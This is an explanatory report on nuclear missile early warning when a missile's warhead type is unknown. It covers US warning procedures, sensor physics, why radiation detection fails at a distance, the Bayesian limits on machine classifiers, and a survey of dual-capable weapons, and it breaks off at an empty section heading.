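# Machine classification in nuclear early warning when the warhead type is unknown

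## What does a warning system report, and who acts on it?

A missile early-warning system is a network of satellites, radars and command centres that detects missile launches and tells a country's leaders whether an attack may be under way. The United States and the Soviet Union built such systems during the Cold War. Russia inherited the Soviet one, and China is now building its own. Pavel Podvig, a specialist on Russian nuclear forces, wrote in a 2002 article that a system must detect missiles long enough before they reach their targets to allow time to work out the scale and origin of the attack, estimate the damage and choose a response. Identifying who fired, what they fired, how many and at which targets is called attack characterisation.

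Many missiles and aircraft are dual-capable, meaning they can carry either nuclear or conventional warheads. One example is China's DF-26, an intermediate-range ballistic missile. A warning system can report that a DF-26 has left a certain part of China on a course towards a certain island, but it cannot reliably report whether that missile carries a nuclear warhead. This uncertainty is called warhead ambiguity. How dangerous it is depends a good deal on who receives the report and how long they have to act on it.

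### From launch to the president

One detailed public account of the American procedure is Strategic Instruction 534-16, a 111-page manual. US Strategic Command, which is in charge of American nuclear forces, issued it in September 2011, and the Nautilus Institute, a research group, obtained a censored copy in 2018 under the Freedom of Information Act. In *Analysis of USSTRATCOM Strategic Instruction 534-16*, the institute's director, Peter Hayes (2026), explains the manual's terms. He cautions that a later instruction may have superseded it and that newer equipment may have replaced much of what it describes, but he thinks the basic design still holds.

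Strategic Command divides warning into the roles of detection, discrimination and notification. If Russia fired a missile at the United States, these would follow roughly in that order.

Detection means picking a real event out of the background, which includes aurora, solar glare, interference and known satellites. Detection of an intercontinental missile starts with infrared satellites, which register the heat of its exhaust while the engines burn in the first few minutes of flight. In 2011, the current American series, the Space-Based Infrared System, began to replace the Defense Support Program satellites, which date from the 1970s. Crews at Buckley Space Force Base in Colorado turn the data into event reports. The Department of Defense's *Military and Security Developments Involving the People's Republic of China 2025* (2025) repeats reports that China's infrared satellites can detect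 an intercontinental missile within 90 seconds of launch, and that an alert reaches a command centre within three to four minutes.

Discrimination means sorting events that threaten American interests from those that do not, using information such as the missile's heading and location. A launch counts as a "missile threat" if it could threaten North America or the waters within 100 nautical miles of its coast, Hawaii, or American forces, interests or allies. This definition depends on where the missile may be going and does not mention the warhead.

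By this stage the missile has climbed high enough for ground radars to pick it up. The US Space Force's warning units have seven of these, in Massachusetts, California, North Dakota, Alaska, Greenland and Britain. A radar bounces radio waves off an object, so it can follow the missile after the engines have stopped, and the things that confuse an infrared sensor mostly do not confuse it. This is the reasoning behind dual phenomenology, the rule that two physically different kinds of sensor must confirm an attack. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026), written for members of the US Congress, gives the official wording: "two independent information sources using different physical principles". The Space Force directive Space Operations Command's *Space Warning Squadrons* (2022) is blunter about why one source is not enough. The infrared satellites, it reads, "cannot,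 by themselves, provide unambiguous strategic warning". (How much a second sensor helps depends on how independent the two really are.)

Notification means sending command centres the results, or in the manual's words, the "who, what, when, and where". Satellite and radar reports go to correlation centres, where staff check whether they describe the same event. The main ones are US Space Command's missile warning centres and the command centre of NORAD, the joint American and Canadian air defence command. NORAD's commander assesses attacks on North America, and regional commanders report on attacks in their own areas. If a regional commander cannot report, Strategic Command takes over.

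*Defensive Watch*, in Air & Space Forces Magazine, describes how people then conferred during the Cold War. NORAD's command director queried sensor sites around the world while the Pentagon's command centre opened a Missile Display Conference, a call that linked the main command posts. The director then told the call whether the launch threatened North America. These calls were routine because other countries often test missiles. Serious cases went to further conferences. Hayes reproduces a 1985 count in which only six events in the late 1970s and early 1980s reached a threat assessment conference.

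If the warning still stands, the president joins an emergency call with the defense secretary and the country's top officers, including the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. They describe the possible attack and go through the options. The president alone decides. The Congressional Research Service explains in a separate primer on launch authority that neither the military nor Congress can overrule the decision. The president can pick one of the war plans prepared in advance or, if there is time, ask Strategic Command for another. He then proves his identity with personal codes, and the order goes out.

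Those who must act on a warning have little time. A missile from Russian territory takes around 30 minutes to reach the United States, and one from a submarine close to the coast perhaps half that. NTI, the Nuclear Threat Initiative, puts the American launch process at two minutes for land-based missiles and twelve for submarine-launched ones. Of the 30 minutes, that leaves the warning crews, commanders and president together at most 28 for a land-based launch or 18 for a submarine launch. The Congressional Research Service reports estimates that the president would have less than ten minutes. Jeffrey Lewis, in a timeline for NTI, allows the president two or three at best, because the crews would first spend much of the half-hour confirming that the attack is real.

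The shorter flight, of fifteen minutes, barely leaves time to respond. A 1975 RAND report, which the National Security Archive (2019) has published in extracts, gave about seven minutes from the president's decision until Minuteman missiles, the American land-based force, reached high altitude. That leaves eight minutes for detection, confirmation, conference and decision. If the first alert takes three or four of those, as the figures for the Chinese satellites suggest, four or five remain for everything else. These numbers come from different decades and countries, so they are only a rough guide, but nobody could investigate the missile's contents in the time left.

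### Strategic warning and theatre warning

The chain described so far provides strategic warning, which alerts national leaders to an attack on the homeland. The same satellites also provide theatre warning, which alerts forces in a region, such as the Pacific or the Middle East, to shorter-range missiles. Strategic Command holds the two to different standards, and the difference matters for dual-capable weapons.

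Strategic warning has to be "timely, accurate, continuous, unambiguous". Theatre commanders cannot wait for that, because a short-range missile may land within minutes, and a soldier who takes shelter because of a mistaken report loses very little. So they have adopted "assured" warning (the manual's term), in which reports go out as fast as possible and commanders accept "the increased likelihood of false event reports". This seems right for sending people to shelters. Strategic Command also concedes that the trade-off is permanent. Each warning role has a rate of anomalous reports that operators can adjust but that "can never be eliminated".

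Under the theatre procedures, a first report contains little information. The crew that detects a launch opens a voice conference and reads from a script, reporting whether there was one launch or several, the nearest country of origin and, where the region's plans require it, the areas at risk. Staff at the Missile Warning Center then work out what happened and brief the theatre users. They are instructed to give a "worst case" and to identify any information they know to be false. For a missile with nuclear and conventional versions, the worst case is presumably the nuclear one, though Hayes quotes nothing to suggest that the rule was written with warheads in mind. A listener who does not know the rule could mistake a deliberately pessimistic account for a finding.

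Several safeguards deal with operator slips. One is two-action release, which in peacetime requires an operator to take two separate steps, such as pressing the release button twice, before a missile report goes out. The same operator takes both steps, unlike under the two-person rule. In a crisis or in wartime, the site commander may reduce the requirement to a single action. This saves time when seconds matter more, but it also removes the safeguard when a mistaken message would do the most harm.

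The manual also lists the mistakes that Strategic Command expects. Crews may report something that did not happen, miss a launch, or report one missile twice under different track numbers. They may also commit "event mistyping", which means reporting a real missile under the wrong category. The uncensored example is a theatre missile reported as a "CEW" event (Hayes expands this as "combined early warning"), or the reverse. The censor has blacked out at least part of the other examples. Strategic Command stresses identifying the event type correctly because the type triggers particular actions at both the operational and the strategic level. A crew that reports the launch, time and place correctly can therefore still start the wrong response if it gets the type wrong.

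All this matters more because theatre and strategic warning share infrared satellites and the ground station at Buckley, although their communications networks are separate. Hayes points out that a technical fault or cyberattack there could affect both. He worries more about speed. In the 1980s, he recalls, experts took some comfort from the loose links between American regional commands, because an error in one command would die out before it reached the centre. He now sees a centrally run system in which a regional event could affect the centre within seconds or minutes. CSIS's *Surveillance, Situational Awareness, and Warning at the Conventional-Strategic Interface* describes a broader trend in which states are merging strategic warning with the surveillance they use for conventional war, which they used to keep well apart.

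Hayes's evidence is a 2011 manual and his own reading of it, and nobody outside the system can check how closely its parts are connected today. The concern fits the DF-26 fairly well. Because it is a regional weapon, American forces would probably first hear of a launch through the theatre channel, which puts speed before certainty, even though the launch would have strategic importance if the missile were nuclear. Hayes is also sceptical of the word "unambiguous", which recurs throughout the manual. Real information is usually degraded, he writes, and a system designed to assume otherwise may mislead the people who rely on it.

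### Launching on warning or riding out the attack

How leaders respond to a warning depends on whether they feel they must act before the missiles land. Launch on warning means launching nuclear weapons after an attack is detected but before its warheads explode. American officials also speak of "launch under attack". The main argument for launching on warning is that an enemy knows where fixed missile silos are and could destroy the missiles in them in a first strike. The alternative is to ride out the attack, find out what it was, and retaliate with the forces that survive, especially submarines at sea.

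The United States and Russia can both launch on warning. *Chinese nuclear weapons, 2026* (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2026) reports that each has large numbers of solid-fuel missiles in silos and the sensors to detect an attack in time, and that each maintains this posture is necessary and stabilising. But the Council on Foreign Relations notes that nothing requires an American president to launch in response to a warning, and that the Biden administration confirmed in 2022 that presidents need not rely on the option. Defenders of the current posture add that a president would be unlikely to read an ambiguous warning as an all-out attack. Critics reply that eliminating the option would remove the temptation to use it on a mistaken report.

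Russia's position is harder to judge. Podvig, who runs the website Russian strategic nuclear forces, lists a wide network of Russian radars, and satellites that send their data through two regional centres to a command centre at Solnechnogorsk, near Moscow. The satellites are the weak part of the system. In late December 2025 he estimated that only one of six still worked, as reported in NV's *Russia loses most of its missile-warning satellite group* (2025). His January 2026 status page lists four as possibly operational, but he thinks reliable detection would probably take ten. When satellites fail, a state is left with only one kind of sensor, radar, which detects the missiles later. In a 2019 post in the website's *Blog archive*, Podvig also questioned whether Russia has a policy of launching on warning, and the post's title says that the Soviet Union did not.

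China is moving towards a capability that its armed forces call "early warning counterstrike", and the Department of Defense judges that they probably made progress on it in 2024. They have added infrared satellites, built large radars that can probably corroborate a satellite alert, and fired several intercontinental missiles in quick succession in an exercise that December. Kristensen and colleagues accept most of these facts but draw more cautious conclusions. The ability to launch quickly in a crisis could also serve to save missiles from a surprise attack, without any standing plan to fire on warning. They also believe that China stores nearly all its warheads apart from the launchers, which would prevent a nuclear counterstrike until crews fitted the warheads. Crews could do this as tension rose, so the capability would matter most in the middle of a conventional war, when dual-capable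 missiles might already be flying.

### Three ways to be wrong

Writers on early warning often use "false positive" for any mistaken warning, Hayes among them. With dual-capable weapons that blurs a distinction worth keeping. A false alarm is a report of an attack when there is none. A false positive is a mistake about a real weapon: it is conventional, and the system or its users take it for nuclear. A false negative is the opposite mistake, in which the weapon is nuclear and they take it for conventional. (A launch that nobody notices is something else again. Strategic Command calls it a "mission failure".)

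Dual phenomenology, the rule that two different kinds of sensor must confirm an attack, guards against false alarms. Solar glare may resemble a launch in infrared satellite data, but it produces no radar echo on a missile's path. The rule does not guard against false positives, in which a real conventional missile is mistaken for a nuclear one. If a conventional DF-26 is flying toward an airfield, the satellite and the radar both correctly detect a missile. The error comes afterwards, when someone assumes the warhead is nuclear. A commander who asks whether the attack is real will hear that two independent sensors agree, and could easily take this as confirmation that the attack is nuclear.

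Waiting also helps less when the warhead type is unknown. A false alarm tends to become clear within minutes, when the expected radar tracks fail to appear, but doubt about a warhead may last until the missile lands. The United States has sensors that detect nuclear detonations, and Strategic Command requires a separate assessment of each one, but these sensors don't show whether a missile in flight carries a nuclear warhead.

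Cruise missiles make the problem harder because they give off little heat and do not follow a ballistic path. *Experts Indicate Evolving Safeguards for Early Warning Counterstrike Posture* (Richter and Tom, 2026) cites a Chinese expert who argued in 2022 that it is virtually impossible to tell whether an American Tomahawk cruise missile in flight carries a nuclear warhead. He thought this might push states to consider using nuclear weapons first.

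### What a machine classifier does

A machine classifier is a program that sorts things into categories. It takes in measurements such as the brightness of an exhaust plume over time, how long the engines burned, the trajectory and the strength of the radar echo. Its designers choose the categories in advance, which might be types of missile or just "launch" and "no launch". The program gives each category a score, usually a probability, with the probabilities adding up to one. In machine learning, the program derives its sorting rule from past examples that people have labelled with the right answer.

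Chinese military researchers have published designs in which such a program combines measurements from many sensors into one verdict on whether an object is a ballistic missile. Richter and Tom acknowledge that this reduces the effect of noise in any one sensor and keeps the system working if a sensor fails. But a single verdict can hide what each sensor contributed. An operator who sees "missile, 97%" may not know whether satellite and radar each detected it or whether a strong signal from one made up for a weak signal from the other, and dual phenomenology depends on knowing that. A separate classifier for each kind of sensor would preserve this check. Richter and Tom suspect that China does not have a robust version of dual phenomenology, but they grant that outsiders cannot be very confident about it.

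A classifier can also only assign probability to the labels it has been given. If those labels are "nuclear" and "conventional", the program will divide its probability between the two for every DF-26, even if the measurements look the same for both versions. The probability on the screen would then depend on something other than the measurements, such as the share of nuclear missiles among the training examples.

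## Can any sensor tell a nuclear warhead from a conventional one?

No sensor in today's early-warning systems can tell a nuclear warhead from a conventional one. Satellites and radars measure the heat of a missile's exhaust and the movement and outline of whatever the missile releases. A warhead is nuclear because it contains a few kilograms of uranium or plutonium inside a closed case, and detectors can pick up the radiation from that material only from within about a hundred metres.

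### Heat, motion and shape

The American warning satellites watch a narrow band of infrared light around 2.7 microns. Geoff Forden's *SBIRS* (Arms Control Wonk, 2008) explains why. Hot water vapour in rocket exhaust glows at that wavelength, and cooler vapour in the air absorbs it, so most of the sunlight reflected off clouds and snow never reaches the satellite. The plume's brightness changes as the missile climbs. At low altitude, leftover fuel burns in the surrounding air, and the plume is brightest at about 20 km. Between roughly 40 and 90 km it fades into what Forden calls a trough, because there is little oxygen left and the exhaust is almost at rest relative to the air. Above that it brightens again.

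This pattern and the length of the burn both depend on the engines and the fuel. The American Physical Society's *Strategic Ballistic Missile Defense* (2025) gives a burn time of three to five minutes for current intercontinental missiles. Analysts can often identify a missile's type by comparing its launch with earlier ones. According to The Space Review, the United States used its Defense Support Program satellites this way to assess new Soviet missiles, combining burn times and trajectories with radio signals intercepted from the rockets.

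The payload affects the burn only through its weight. A heavier warhead leaves the missile moving a little more slowly when the engines stop, so a large weight difference between the nuclear and conventional versions might be visible in its track. But crews also vary the speed to suit the range, and engineers can add ballast to a light warhead.

Once the engines stop, radar takes over the tracking. Repeated position measurements give the missile's speed and, since an unpowered object follows a predictable curve, the area where it will probably land. The strength of the echo, known as the radar cross-section, depends on the object's size, shape and surface and on the angle from which the radar illuminates it. If the object tumbles or wobbles, the echo rises and falls in a rhythm that gives some idea of its shape and mass distribution. In the last minute or so, air resistance slows light objects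 more than heavy ones of the same shape, which allows a rough estimate of mass.

All of this describes the outside of the object and its weight, and an attacker can change both. The American Physical Society points out that a warhead is only about a metre long and can look much like the spent final stage or other debris. An attacker can alter the warhead's shape or coating, change how it moves, or hide it inside a balloon.

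The word "discrimination" causes some confusion here because it refers to two tasks other than telling nuclear warheads from conventional ones. Strategic Command uses it for sorting threatening launches from harmless ones. In missile defence, according to a definition by the scientific advisory panel JASON, quoted by the Federation of American Scientists (FAS), it means picking out the lethal re-entry vehicles (the cases that carry warheads back through the atmosphere) from decoys and discarded parts. The Long Range Discrimination Radar in Alaska is named for this second task. Hair (2025), in *Long Range Discrimination Radar (LRDR) successfully tracks ballistic missile during test (FTX-26a)*, reports that the radar first tracked a live target representing an intercontinental missile in June 2025.

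### Why radiation is no help at a distance

Uranium and plutonium emit neutrons and gamma rays, which are high-energy light. Both spread out as they travel, so doubling the distance cuts the signal to a quarter. The natural background radiation from cosmic rays, soil and steel stays roughly the same, so beyond some distance the signal is too weak to distinguish from it.

These distances come from *Detecting Nuclear Warheads* (Fetter, Frolov and colleagues, 1990), a joint study by American and Soviet scientists. They modelled four simple weapons, each with a uranium or plutonium core surrounded by a dense layer called a tamper. They then calculated the maximum distance at which a portable detector would register a signal five standard deviations above the average background. Each range in the table runs from the distance for a hand-held detector to the distance for one weighing about 100 kilograms.

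| Counting time | Plutonium core, by neutrons | Uranium core and uranium tamper, by gamma rays | Uranium core and tungsten tamper, by neutrons |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 second | 5–15 m | 3–5 m | under 0.1 m |
| 1 minute | 15–40 m | 8–15 m | 0.1–0.3 m |
| 1 hour | 40–110 m | 20–40 m | 0.4–0.9 m |

These are theoretical maximums because they assume a steady, well-known background. The design in the last column is a deliberate worst case. Fetter and colleagues doubted that either country had such a weapon but thought one could probably be built.

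Bigger detectors and longer counts don't help much, because range grows only with the fourth root of detector area or counting time. Extending the range of a one-minute count from 40 metres to 100 km would take a detector covering more than ten million square kilometres, even if the air absorbed no neutrons. The plutonium models emit about 400,000 neutrons a second, so a satellite in geostationary orbit, 36,000 km up, would receive about one neutron per square metre every 1,300 years.

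The best-known field test took place on 5 July 1989, when the Soviet navy let American and Soviet scientists take seven kinds of detector to the cruiser *Slava*, off Yalta in the Black Sea. The ship carried one nuclear-armed cruise missile in a launch tube on its deck. *Gamma-Ray Measurements of a Soviet Cruise-Missile Warhead* (Fetter, Cochran and colleagues, 1990) gives the results from a portable germanium detector, which measures the energy of each gamma ray precisely enough to identify the isotope that emitted it. The detector registered 393 counts a second on top of the tube, 73 cm from the warhead, and clearly showed both uranium-235 and plutonium-239. The rate was 36 on the adjacent empty tube and 11 on the deck 27 and 32 metres away, where almost all of it was background.

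They calculated that the detector could have identified the isotopes from about four metres away. Looking only for a raised total count would have worked at 13 to 20 metres if the background had been uniform. But the background varied by a factor of two around the ship, which cut the range to between two and five metres.

A Soviet team did better with neutrons. Belyaev, Lebedev and colleagues (1990), in *The Black Sea Experiment*, describe a helicopter system designed to detect a single warhead from up to 100 to 150 metres. Two helicopters flew slowly past the *Slava*, one about 30 metres away and the other 76. Both located the section of the ship that held the missile after no more than ten seconds of counting there. The closer one measured 6.9 counts a second above background, well over its detection threshold of 2.5, while the farther one measured 2.9, just over its threshold of 2.7. Chance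 variation in the background probably helped the farther detection, because scaling the closer reading by distance gives only about one count a second at 76 metres. Fetter and von Hippel (1990), in *The Black Sea Experiment*, report the same figure for that pass.

Conditions for detection were also unusually good because, as Fetter and von Hippel note, the launcher stood unshielded in an exposed position above the deck. Even so, a third team failed to detect the warhead with a quarter-square-metre array of gamma-ray detectors on a ship passing alongside.

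Another approach, called active interrogation, is to fire a beam at the object and measure what comes back. This is normally even more sensitive to distance, because the beam spreads out on the way there and the response spreads out on the way back, so the signal falls with the fourth power of distance. A narrow beam avoids the loss on the way there. Huber (2026), in *Verification of the Outer Space Treaty with active interrogation*, recalls that the Strategic Defense Initiative, the American missile-defence programme of the 1980s, studied particle beams that might have examined objects 1,000 km away in tens of milliseconds, though the satellites would have been immense. The beam was also meant to tell heavy warheads from light decoys by the particles each gave off, which depend on how much mass the beam passes through. A conventional warhead is also heavy, so this test might not distinguish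 it from a nuclear one. The same beam could have disabled its target within seconds, which would have reduced the need to identify the warhead.

Recent proposals work at a few kilometres, but too slowly to use on a missile that lands within half an hour. *Verification of the Outer Space Treaty with Cosmic Protons* (Danagoulian, 2025) simulates a small satellite flying four kilometres from a suspected nuclear weapon in orbit. Natural radiation would knock neutrons out of the weapon's uranium, and the detector would catch about five of them in 7.2 days. Huber's plan uses a weak beam at close range and would take five years to inspect 7,852 satellites, with their owners' agreement.

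### The limit on any algorithm

All this puts a limit on what software can do. Suppose that *x* stands for everything the sensors have measured about a missile. The likelihood ratio is the probability of getting *x* from a nuclear missile divided by the probability of getting it from a conventional one. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, then gives:

odds of nuclear after the measurement = likelihood ratio × odds of nuclear before it

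If the nuclear and conventional versions of a missile produce the same signals, the likelihood ratio is 1 and the odds don't change. If analysts thought beforehand that one such missile in ten was nuclear, they should still think so after looking at the data.

A better algorithm cannot solve this problem, because a classifier works only from the measurements. If these follow the same pattern for both versions, its answers will too. A program that labels 80% of the nuclear missiles "nuclear" will also label 80% of the conventional ones "nuclear". The most accurate strategy is to always guess the more common type. If one missile in ten is nuclear, a program that always answers "conventional" is right 90% of the time but misses every nuclear weapon.

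In practice, the signals may differ slightly, for example because one warhead weighs a little more than the other. Outsiders cannot check this for a missile like the DF-26. Any such difference slightly raises the limit on accuracy. Let *d* be the largest gap that any rule can achieve between the share of nuclear missiles it labels "nuclear" and the share of conventional missiles it labels "nuclear". If the two kinds are equally common, no rule can be right more often than (1 + *d*)/2. If *d* is 0.1, the limit is 55%, compared with 50% for a coin toss. A program would need recorded flights of both versions to find even that gap, and the attacker could close it with ballast.

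Huber's inspection plan also uses a likelihood ratio, and it works there because the warheads in his simulation give off slow neutrons that an ordinary satellite does not.

### What target-recognition programs classify

Published research on recognising missile targets deals with differences that can be observed from outside. An early example is Resch's *Exo-atmospheric Discrimination of Thrust Termination Debris and Missile Segments*. Resch trained a neural network to distinguish the re-entry vehicle from other missile parts and debris above the atmosphere, using how each object's infrared signal changed over several seconds. The network found the re-entry vehicle in 97% of 90 randomly chosen scenarios.

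That means about three misses. With so few cases, the true miss rate could plausibly be from 1% to 9%. All the signals came from a simulation, so the result also depends on how well the simulation matched real debris. Richter and Tom give no accuracy figures for the Chinese multi-sensor designs, one of which comes from researchers linked to a missile test complex in Xinjiang.

Even separating warheads from decoys remains difficult outside the laboratory. The American Physical Society found that no missile defence developed so far had proved effective against realistic intercontinental threats. One reason is that defenders are unlikely to know in advance what the decoys look like. Still, a light decoy and a heavy warhead differ physically, and a program could learn to detect that difference. A network that scored 100% on Resch's task would identify the re-entry vehicle but not whether its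 contents were nuclear.

### Clues from outside the signal

Analysts are left with circumstantial evidence, such as the type of missile, the unit that fired it, what happened at its base beforehand, how many were fired and where they seem to be heading. Under Bayes' rule, a clue helps if it appears more often with one kind of warhead than with the other. Suppose the missile has a one-in-ten chance of being nuclear, and analysts see something three times as common before nuclear launches as before conventional ones. The odds that it is nuclear rise from 1:9 to 3:9, a probability of 25%. This result depends on the threefold ratio, which is difficult to establish.

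The type of missile used to be an excellent clue to its warhead. In *Is It a Nuke?*, a study of uncertainty about warheads before launch, James Acton (2020) cites a 1961 American estimate that an early Soviet missile, the SS-1B, typically missed by around 900 metres. It had about a 5% chance of directly hitting a building as big as the Pentagon. Accuracy got worse with range, so only nuclear warheads made sense beyond a few hundred kilometres, and anyone who identified a long-range missile knew it was nuclear. Better guidance has since made long-range conventional missiles useful. American analysts are now unsure whether some foreign weapons have a nuclear version at all.

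Identifying the launching unit can reveal more about the warhead, at least in China, which seems to keep nuclear and conventional missiles in separate brigades. If satellites track a launcher from a nuclear brigade's garrison to the launch site, that is strong evidence that its missile is nuclear. But Acton warns that the two kinds of brigade may deploy to overlapping areas, and that Chinese concealment could make launchers hard to track after they leave the garrison. Russia appears to keep few, if any, of its dual-capable missiles and aircraft in separate nuclear and conventional units.

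Analysts can also watch storage sites, convoys and guards for signs that warheads are on the move. Seeing such signs is more informative than not seeing them, because warheads are small and easy to miss. In 1962 the Soviet Union shipped about eighty coastal-defence cruise missiles to Cuba, with nuclear warheads for them. American intelligence spotted the missiles but wrongly judged them conventional, and the military planned an invasion of the island on that basis. In 1973, during the Yom Kippur War, the United States made the opposite mistake, believing that Soviet nuclear warheads were on their way to Egypt. Today NATO has trouble telling which warheads are loaded on, or available to, Russia's dual-capable forces in Kaliningrad, which borders NATO territory.

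The number of missiles is weaker evidence of warhead type than it looks. A single missile could be a nuclear warning shot, and a salvo of fifty could be a conventional attack on airfields. Acton describes a long-running dispute over whether a country would answer a small attack with an immediate nuclear strike. Optimists say it would have no good reason to, since a few missiles could not destroy its nuclear forces. Pessimists reply that it might take them for the start of a larger attack. Neither side claims that a small number of missiles shows the warheads are conventional.

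The apparent target is also weak evidence of the warhead type. A radar track gives only a target area, and an attacker might use either kind of warhead against an air base or command post inside it.

Clues also overlap. If one intelligence report is the source for both a brigade's nuclear role and its reinforced guard, an analyst who multiplies the odds for each clue may be counting the same source twice. Acton finds that leaders tend to assume the worst when analysts can't decide. During the Cuban crisis, American decision-makers treated two types of Soviet aircraft as nuclear-armed with little direct evidence. A program that learned its starting odds from such judgments would reproduce the same caution.

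### Cruise missiles, gliders and bombers

Cruise missiles give off little heat, and because they can turn in flight, their current heading may be a poor guide to their target. The clues available before launch are also weaker. Fetter, Cochran and colleagues noted that nuclear and conventional versions of sea-launched cruise missiles often look identical, and Acton adds that air-launched ones are hard to observe until they fly. Russia's navy carries nuclear and conventional cruise missiles on the same attack submarines, so even tracking the submarine that launched a missile would not reveal the warhead type.

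Hypersonic gliders launch on rockets, with the same bright plume as ballistic missiles, then glide through the upper atmosphere at more than five times the speed of sound. Researchers disagree about how visible they are while gliding. Tracy and Wright (2020), in *Modelling the Performance of Hypersonic Boost-Glide Missiles*, calculated that existing satellites could still detect them by the heat of their flight. *Computational Fluid Dynamics Analysis of the Infrared Emission* (2022) put the heat much lower, too low for the older Defense Support Program satellites to detect, although newer American sensors might still pick it up.

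The United States is adding satellites in lower orbits partly for this purpose. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Why Hypersonic Missiles’ Greatest Strength Also Makes Them Vulnerable* reports plans for more than 90 in low orbit and 27 in medium orbit before the end of the decade. They should make a glider easier to follow, but its target may stay uncertain until late in the flight because it can manoeuvre. Better tracking also does not show whether the warhead is nuclear.

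Bombers are slower than missiles, which gives the other side hours to watch them, and they can turn back. Infrared satellites sometimes detect them too, because the sensors register jet afterburners, as Hayes notes. But the weapons are usually out of sight inside the aircraft, and every American aircraft with a nuclear role also has a conventional one.

An observer who correctly identifies an aircraft can still be wrong about whether it can carry nuclear weapons. In 1948 the United States sent B-29 bombers to Europe as a warning to Moscow and described them as "atomic-capable", although those particular aircraft lacked the equipment to carry atomic bombs. In 2017 it flew B-1B bombers near North Korea as a conventional show of force. The B-1B had lost its nuclear role in 1994 and was later modified so that it could not carry nuclear weapons, but North Korea still called one of the exercises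 a "nuclear bomb dropping drill".

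## Which weapons leave the warhead in doubt, and what happened when they were fired?

Observers may be unsure which warhead a weapon carries for two main reasons. Some weapons can carry either a nuclear or a conventional warhead, so an observer can identify the exact missile on a launcher and still not know what it carries. Others come in separate nuclear and conventional versions that look alike, so an observer may not know which one they are seeing.

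China's DF-26 can carry a nuclear or a conventional warhead. In 2024 the US Defense Intelligence Agency published a photograph of one with a hinged door over the payload, through which crews can load either type, The Washington Times reported. Because a sharper picture of the missile would not show which warhead is inside, analysts would need to see the warhead being loaded, or see the launcher meet a vehicle that transports nuclear warheads. Acton considers such a meeting strong grounds for concluding that the missile is nuclear.

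By 2020 the DF-21, an older Chinese missile with a shorter range, had two nuclear and two conventional versions. One of the nuclear versions, the DF-21A, was easy to recognise in satellite images because its canister had a flat top and rode on a two-piece tractor-trailer, while the conventional versions had a long-nosed canister on a one-piece vehicle. An image classifier could learn that difference. Little is publicly known about what the other nuclear version, which China first deployed in about 2015 or 2016, looks like. The visible differences are in the canister and the truck, so they help only until launch.

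### The main systems in 2026

Acton's 2020 list covered the aircraft and ground-launched missiles of China, Russia and NATO. The table updates it and adds some sea-launched weapons and the forces of India, Pakistan and North Korea.

| Country | Weapon | Source of doubt | Position in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| China | DF-26 ballistic missile | Takes either warhead | In about seven brigades |
| China | DF-21 ballistic missile | Separate versions | DF-26 seems to have replaced the nuclear versions |
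| China | DF-17 hypersonic glider | Disputed | Its brigades appear to be conventional, but some US analysts have thought it takes either warhead |
| China | DF-27 long-range missile | Disputed | Conventional version in service; nuclear role unclear |
| China | H-6 bombers | Take either | Nuclear role revived, mainly with the H-6N version |
| Russia | Iskander-M, Kinzhal and Oreshnik ballistic missiles | Take either warhead | All fired at Ukraine; Oreshnik is new since 2020 |
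| Russia | 9M729 and Kalibr cruise missiles | Take either warhead | Both fired at Ukraine |
| Russia | Kh-101 and Kh-102 cruise missiles | Separate versions | Conventional Kh-101 fired at Ukraine |
| Russia | Tu-95MS, Tu-160 and Tu-22M3 bombers | Take either | In service |
| United States | B-2 and B-52H bombers | Take either | In service |
| United States and NATO allies | F-15E, F-16, F-35A and Tornado aircraft | Take either | F-35A has gained a nuclear role since 2020 |
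| United States | Nuclear sea-launched cruise missile | Would share vessels with conventional missiles | Planned |
| France | Rafale aircraft | Take either | In service |
| India | Prithvi and Agni-2 ballistic missiles | Take either warhead | No official confirmation for Agni-2 |
| India | BrahMos cruise missile | Disputed | US intelligence has judged it conventional only |
| Pakistan | Ghaznavi and Shaheen-1 ballistic missiles, Babur cruise missile | Take either warhead | In service |
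| Pakistan | Abdali ballistic missile | Disputed | Officials imply a nuclear role; a former officer doubts it |
| North Korea | Ballistic missiles with ranges of about 300 to 1,500 km | May take either warhead | Little reliable information |

With the DF-26, China has moved from separate nuclear and conventional missiles that look alike to a single missile that can carry either warhead, which is harder to classify from images. NATO's aircraft have always posed this problem of interchangeable weapons. Kristensen, Korda and colleagues (2026), in *United States nuclear weapons, 2026*, estimate that about 100 American tactical nuclear bombs are at European bases, where the aircraft that would drop them also train for conventional war.

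The disputes in the table are hard to resolve because outsiders can observe so little evidence of nuclear warheads. No state has tested a missile with a live nuclear warhead for decades, and crews seem to keep dual-capable weapons without nuclear warheads in peacetime. To find evidence of a nuclear role, an outsider would have to learn of a secret warhead programme or observe specialised troops practising with a dummy warhead. Acton found that official American assessments over about ten years contradicted one another on whether several Chinese cruise missiles had a nuclear role.

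Governments may encourage doubt about which warhead a missile carries. Official Pakistani sources imply that the Abdali can carry nuclear warheads, but a former officer of the Strategic Plans Division, which manages the country's nuclear weapons, has suggested that it is conventional and that Pakistan cultivates the doubt. Acton thought in 2020 that some of North Korea's newest short-range missiles might be purely conventional. In 2023 North Korea displayed a small warhead, the Hwasan-31, with posters showing it inside several short-range weapons. The display makes it harder to assume that any of those weapons is conventional, though it does not prove that the warhead works or that North Korea has many of them.

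### Conventional missiles that can cross an ocean

When Acton wrote, no state appeared to have an intercontinental missile that could carry either a nuclear or a conventional warhead. Such missiles were not accurate enough for conventional warheads, but he did not expect that to last. Under President George W. Bush, the Pentagon had already sought to replace the nuclear warheads on some submarine-launched Trident missiles with conventional ones. Congress refused to fund the plan, partly because another country might mistake the launch of a conventional Trident for a nuclear attack.

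China now seems to have gone further with the DF-27, which the Department of Defense's 2025 report on China lists among the conventional missiles already in service, with a range of 5,000 to 8,000 km. The usual threshold for an intercontinental missile is 5,500 km, and at 8,000 km the DF-27 could reach Alaska and Hawaii from north-eastern China. It is much less clear whether it has a nuclear version. Two brigades, at Leping and Changzhi, may operate the DF-27, but either may instead have a different missile with an established nuclear role.

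The DF-27's range matters because it affects who would receive the warning. A DF-27 flying towards Alaska would set off the strategic procedure, in which intercontinental missiles have until now been taken to be nuclear, whereas a DF-26 launched at Guam would not.

### How armed forces deploy them

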